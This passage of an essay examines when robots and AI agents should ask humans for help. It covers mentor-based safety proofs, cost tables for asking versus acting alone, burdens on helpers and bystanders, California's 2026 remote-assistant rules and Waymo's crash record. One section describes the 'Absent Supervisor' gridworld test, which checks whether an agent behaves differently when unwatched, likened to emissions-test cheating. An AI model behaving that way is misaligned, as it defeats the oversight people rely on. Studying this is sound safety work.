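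Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to update their software. It estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles (Fortune, 2023). If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, that would mean one such crash every 11 weeks to two years.

### Guarantees that depend on a mentor

Some mistakes can't be undone, so an agent can't safely learn to avoid them by trial and error. Theorists at the University of California, Berkeley, have studied whether an agent can solve this problem by asking for help from a mentor, who shows it what to do in its current situation.

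*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that faces a long series of situations and, in each, either acts or asks a mentor. The agent's score is the product of each action's probability of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. Even an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

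The agent's regret is the gap between its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's. The aim is for total regret to approach zero as the number of steps grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of them.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. The situations may fall into so many unrelated groups that an answer about one group gives no information about the others, and the agent has to guess in every group it has never asked about.

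The positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern simple enough to learn, and advice must carry over between similar situations. If x is the current situation and y an earlier one, the second assumption is

loss of safety from using the mentor's advice for y in x ≤ L × distance between x and y

where L is a fixed number. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

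The algorithm works in three steps:

1. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, based on earlier answers.
2. It looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If even that situation is further away than a set distance, ε, the agent asks the mentor and does as shown. Otherwise it follows its own prediction.

The agent also sometimes asks at random to improve its predictions. Learning keeps the number of wrong predictions low, and the distance rule limits the harm from each to L × ε. If the agent makes 50 mistakes and each adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, the total added risk is at most half a percentage point.

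Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to getting things done. They proved that an agent can come close to the mentor's average reward while needing help in a vanishing share of steps, even where some errors are permanent and nobody can reset it. The price is a large number of questions. With T steps, and n numbers needed to describe a situation, their upper limit on questions grows in proportion to

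T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2))

Leaving out constant factors, the limit over a million steps would be about 32,000 questions if one number described each situation, and about 530,000 if ten numbers did. A robot's camera image contains far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has.

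The mentor in these proofs does not have to be perfect, because the agent only tries to match the mentor's performance. In the CoBot model's terms, accuracy (η) can be below 1, but availability (α) must be 1 because the mentor answers every question before the agent has to act. The distance rule protects the agent only if the agent gets an answer in each unfamiliar situation.

The guarantee can fail even if only a small share of questions go unanswered. Suppose an agent asks 1,000 questions about unfamiliar situations and the mentor answers 99% of them. If the agent has to guess in the remaining ten, and each guess has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, it has only an 11% chance of avoiding one. An action that was safe in every situation would solve the problem, because the agent could take it whenever a question went unanswered and lose only time. But the agent in the theory doesn't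 initially know which actions are safe, and even standing still can be dangerous, as it is for a car on a railway crossing.

The 2025 paper notes that "a mentor may not always be available" and proposes research on agents that learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, as a person might after food poisoning. The earlier paper is stricter about high-stakes applications. It says they should make sure that an almost always safe mentor is present, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. A robot following this advice would not start a dangerous job until somebody had confirmed that they were on duty.

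### The absent-supervisor test

"Absent Supervisor", a well-known test in AI safety, addresses a different problem: whether an agent behaves the same with or without a supervisor. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced it as one of a set of simple computer environments. The agent has to reach a goal on a small grid, either by a long path or by a short cut across a yellow tile. In some runs, a supervisor punishes the agent for stepping on the tile. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there, and it should take the long path either way.

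*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a version in which the supervisor is present half the time and the tile carries a penalty of 30 points. Without the supervisor, the shortcut earns a visible score of 47, but the true score, which the agent can't see, is 17 because the tile is just as undesirable when nobody is watching. *AI Safety Gridworlds* compares this with diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

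The agent on the grid doesn't ask for help. Its supervisor would punish it rather than help it, and the test is whether it behaves the same when the supervisor is absent. A robot that needs help often has to behave differently when nobody is there. CoBot, for example, leaves an empty lift to look for help in the offices. An agent could therefore pass this test by taking the long path every time and still have no sensible plan for an unanswered request.

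## Does asking for help remove risk or move it to others?

A robot that stops in a road to wait for an answer may avoid hitting a pedestrian but delay an ambulance. Cases like this suggest a general argument against relying on help requests:

1. When a robot defers to a helper, the helper's error or absence replaces the robot's own error as a possible cause of harm.
2. Helpers make more errors and miss more requests as the number of requests grows.
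3. Some of the resulting costs fall on people who never agreed to bear them.
4. Therefore, asking for help moves risk to other people instead of removing it.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true, because a risk transfer can also reduce total expected harm. A risk transfer is a change in who causes or suffers a possible harm. Total expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability, whoever suffers them. Suppose a fleet of robots would injure ten pedestrians a year without help. With help, it injures two, but it also blocks traffic often enough to injure one driver. Total injuries fall from ten to three, but driving near the robots becomes more dangerous.

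### The cost of asking and the cost of acting alone

Let p be the probability that the robot's own guess is wrong, and C the harm that a wrong decision would cause. Acting alone then has an expected cost of pC. The cost of asking depends on the helper's availability (α) and accuracy (η), the cost of the request itself (λ) and the harm that the fallback action would do (D):

expected cost of asking = λ + α(1 − η)C + (1 − α)D

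The middle term covers wrong answers and the last term covers silence. Unlike the CoBot model, this formula counts λ even when nobody replies.

Suppose that p is 20%, C is 100 and λ is 0.5. An attentive helper answers 90% of requests and gets 95% of those right. An overused helper answers 60% and gets 85% of those right. A mild fallback, such as waiting at the edge of a pavement, counts as a loss of 5, while a harmful one, such as stopping in front of a fire station, counts as a loss of 40.

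| Expected cost | Robot acts alone | Attentive helper, mild fallback | Overused helper, mild fallback | Overused helper, harmful fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request itself | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong decisions | 20 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Fallback action | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 20 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 25.5 |

Asking an attentive helper removes almost three quarters of the expected cost. Asking an overused helper is still better than acting alone in this example, but a robot whose own guess is wrong only 10% of the time should act alone, because the expected cost of doing so is 10. If the fallback is also harmful, the robot should act alone even with a 20% chance of error.

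Dividing each total by C gives the chance of error above which asking is worthwhile: 5.5%, 11.5% and 25.5%. A robot with a 3% chance of error therefore makes matters worse by consulting even the attentive helper, who is wrong more often than the robot is. (People probably make fewer mistakes on easy questions, which would lower the threshold.)

The first premise is correct that asking for help replaces one source of error with another, but the new source can be much smaller, and it can harm different people. If the helper's mistakes are unrelated to the robot's, then in 100 answered requests the attentive helper corrects 19 of the robot's 20 wrong guesses and replaces 4 of its 80 right ones with wrong answers. Anyone hurt in those four cases would have been safe if the robot had acted alone. The wrong answer in Austin may also have replaced a right guess, if the car would otherwise have stayed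 behind the stop arms.

### Too many requests, or too few

The evidence that needless alarms make people less responsive varies with the setting. Nurses in a children's hospital responded more slowly after many needless alarms, but air traffic controllers who received more false alerts did not seem to neglect the true ones.

To see how overuse can do harm, suppose a fleet faces 30 uncertain decisions an hour. The robots' guesses have a 20% chance of being wrong on ten of these decisions and an 8% chance on the other 20. One person helps the whole fleet, and performs like the attentive helper when receiving ten requests an hour and like the overused helper when receiving 30. The fallback is mild.

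| The robots ask about | Expected cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 360 |
| The ten riskiest decisions | 215 |
| All 30 decisions | 345 |

Each of the 20 extra requests looks worthwhile by itself, because an attentive helper would reduce its expected cost from 8 to 5.5, but together they tire the helper and undo about 90% of the benefit of asking. Three helpers with ten requests each would reduce the total cost to 165, before wages. The second premise therefore depends partly on staffing, which a company can change.

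Asking less often has its own drawbacks. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a classic paper on industrial plants and aircraft, pointed out that a designer who tries to eliminate the human operator still leaves that person the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate". Losing the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder, for three reasons:

- Manual skills deteriorate when people don't use them.
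- People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often.
- Someone who has not been controlling a process doesn't know its current state. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

A remote assistant who joins a street scene for a few seconds has no such preparation. Assistants for a large fleet may get plenty of practice with common requests, but each might see a flooded underpass only once a year. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. She recommended regular hands-on control or simulator practice. She thought that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they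 shouldn't build the plant.

She argues from experience in process control and does not measure how well anyone helps robots. But her argument undermines the idea that a better robot, which asks only about the hardest cases, automatically makes its helpers' job safer. Fewer requests reduce overload, but the remaining ones may require more skill from people who get less practice.

### People who never agreed to help

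The third premise holds for some helpers more than others. Users get something in return for helping, and supervisors are paid to answer, although they may have little control over how many robots they serve. Other people help because a robot has become part of their workplace or is blocking their way.

In more than 120 hours of fieldwork for *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) found that delivery robots in Seoul depend on several such groups. Operators in ordinary clothes and face masks followed the robots, corrected their routes and hid in nearby buildings so that customers wouldn't see them. Shop staff had to carry orders outside, whereas a human courier would have come in to collect them. Staff also had to load the orders and split large ones between robots. If they didn't open a robot's lid in time, an app kept beeping and they got a phone call. "I'm alone at the counter and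 can't keep up," one worker said. The fieldwork shows that the robots gave shop staff new work, but not whether total work rose or fell.

Passers-by sometimes do a company's work unpaid, as when people in Tallinn freed delivery robots stuck in snow. Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022) concluded in *With a Little Help of Humans* that human help is a reasonable way to deal with such problems, but also raised ethical questions about commercial technology that relies on passers-by. In Dobrosovestnova's later thesis, *Inconsequential Encounters* (2025), people variously saw helping as care, work or an unnecessary dependency.

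The favours robots ask of the public are usually small. If a company had 2,000 robots and each needed one 30-second favour a day, the public would give the company almost 17 hours of free labour a day, about as much as two full-time employees. Each person would lose only a moment, so the objection is mainly about fairness to the workers the company would otherwise pay.

A field study on a university campus suggests that most bystanders feel free to refuse. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), researchers secretly steered a robot with an "on delivery" sign to a puddle full of leaves, where they made it act unsure whether it could go on. Anyone who looked through a peephole could read its request for help. People intervened 29 times in 15.5 hours. The study's traffic counts imply that roughly 13,000 people went past, although the robot wasn't asking for help the whole time. The researchers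 interviewed 24 helpers, and 13 described the experience positively.

The researchers also interviewed 21 people who noticed the robot and walked on. Nine hadn't realised it needed help. Another nine knew it did but left it alone, mostly because it was somebody else's property or they felt unqualified. These results weaken the charge that robots exploit bystanders, but they also mean a company can't count on a bystander to clear a blocked path.

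People who can't easily get past a stuck robot have less choice. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) notes that delivery robots face challenges on pavements similar to those faced by people with mobility disabilities, and may become obstacles too. Most pedestrians can step into the road to get round a stuck robot, but a wheelchair user may have to turn back. An average value for D would hide this difference.

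Emergency crews can't ignore a vehicle that blocks their route either. During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars and that emergency workers moved at least two of them. At the city's hearing in March, officials and Waymo agreed that removing disabled robotaxis relied too much on emergency workers.

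In the last column of the first table, expected harm to the people whom the robot's mistakes would have hurt falls from 20 to 9, but the fallback action exposes others to a new harm of 16. A company that counted only its robots' collisions would record an improvement even though total harm had risen.

### Who gets the blame

Asking for help can also move responsibility. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the public and the law may blame the nearest human operator for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. Elish called this operator a moral crumple zone because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

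One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that this account leaves out the control room's designers and the managers who had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters.

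She also discusses the Uber crash in Tempe. The car's operator faced possible manslaughter charges when the article appeared. That case is less clear-cut, because the car gave no useful warning but the operator had been watching television instead of the road.

Whether a remote assistant is a moral crumple zone depends on what they could see, how long they had and which replies the interface allowed. An assistant who clicks "No" while a school bus's stop arm is plainly visible bears some responsibility, but much less if they have to answer an ambiguous question about a blurred image. In both cases, the company chose the question's wording, the staffing and the robot's threshold for asking.

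Misplaced blame can increase future risk. Waymo's policy of withdrawing an assistant's certification after a mistake may remove a careless person from the job. But if a confusing question caused the mistake, the next assistant will face the same question.

Bystanders could end up in a similar position. Two people in the campus study pushed the robot forward after deciding the path was clear. If a robot then rolled into a cyclist, witnesses might blame the person who pushed it, even though that person had no training and was only trying to help. Two of the people who walked past said they were afraid of breaking the robot.

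### New rules for remote assistants

In April 2026, California adopted rules that give companies more responsibility for these costs. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the main provisions. Companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an electronic order. Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law.

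Remote assistants need training, certification and a driving licence, though the California State Assembly reports that a foreign licence is acceptable. They must also be able to immobilise a vehicle and follow emergency workers' instructions.

Addressing the notice to the company makes it harder to treat a violation as one assistant's personal failure. But the rules specify no penalty for a notice, and it is unclear what the DMV would do. Limits on working hours are also incomplete. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit, and the Assembly's briefing mentions none for remote assistants.

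The rules also require companies to report when a car is immobilised in a traffic lane, including how long it stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. However, a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely, so a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes until an assistant answers and then drives on by itself does not count. This definition would have excluded more than 96% of the stops of at least two minutes that Waymo reported for the blackout. None of the new reports the Assembly lists includes the number of help requests.

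Other proposals would go further. A revised bill in Washington, DC, would let the city limit remote operators' hours and set a ratio of operators to vehicles (Rogers, *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, 2026). Both measures address overload directly, although a fixed ratio may require too few operators in a blackout and more than needed on a quiet night. A bill in Congress would set national standards to stop driverless vehicles from impeding emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). Senator Markey is preparing legislation on remote assistants (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*).

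The legal scholar Matthew Wansley proposes a more flexible approach in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026). Regulators would use adversarial audits and simulated emergencies to look for unreasonable risks, and companies would decide how to manage those risks. A simulated blackout could show how much human helpers' availability and accuracy fall when requests surge, before a real surge harms anyone on the street.

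### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo's safety record is the best evidence that a system that asks for help can reduce total harm. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo estimates that at least 841 people avoided injury.

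The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reached a similar result with earlier data. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) excludes incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, which left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample was small. IIHS had to use Waymo's own mileage figures and could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish theirs.

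These figures cover the cars and their remote assistants together. If the assistants' wrong answers often led to serious crashes, the combined record would probably be much worse. This is good evidence that such a system doesn't merely replace the robot's errors with equally harmful human ones.

The figures do not isolate the effect of asking for help, because they compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, not with the same cars operating without assistants. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars had 18. Without assistants, the cars might have had 40, meaning that asking prevented 22, or 17, meaning that asking caused one. Much of Waymo's advantage over human drivers could come from avoiding crashes caused by drinking, drowsiness or phone use.

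A crash count also leaves out most of the harm from stopping and waiting, such as harm to a patient whose ambulance arrived late or strain on an overworked assistant. But blocked roads and delayed crews would need to have caused hundreds of injuries missing from the crash data to cancel the benefit Waymo estimates. The known incidents do not suggest harm on that scale.

A good average can hide problems in particular settings. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after the incidents in closed lanes and at a rolling police roadblock. Waymo says nobody was hurt. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's frequent changes to its software and vehicles also make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven earlier. He added that "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes".

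### The missing request rates

Nobody outside the companies knows how much remote assistants contribute, because none of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned would disclose how often its vehicles ask for help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the vehicles are. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) accepted that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

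With Waymo's staffing, assistants who spent 30 seconds on each request and never paused could answer at most about 2.8 requests an hour per vehicle. The real number of answers could be a small fraction of that. The number of requests could still exceed this limit, because the cars resolve most of them before an assistant replies.

A request rate alone would be weak evidence of safety. A high rate could mean that the cars are incompetent or that their designers are cautious. If regulators treated a low rate as a sign of quality, a company could improve its figure by raising the threshold for asking, so that its cars acted on doubtful guesses more often. The rate would be more useful if published with the share of requests answered in time, the accuracy of the answers and the harm caused by stops.

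Companies could also measure p, the hardest part of the comparison for an outsider to estimate. Each time a car asked for help, the company would record what the car would have done alone, and reviewers would later judge that choice and the assistant's answer against the full recording. If the car's choice was wrong in 20% of cases and the assistant's answer in 5%, asking would prevent many more errors than it caused. If both were wrong equally often, the assistants would add delay and take the blame without improving the decisions.
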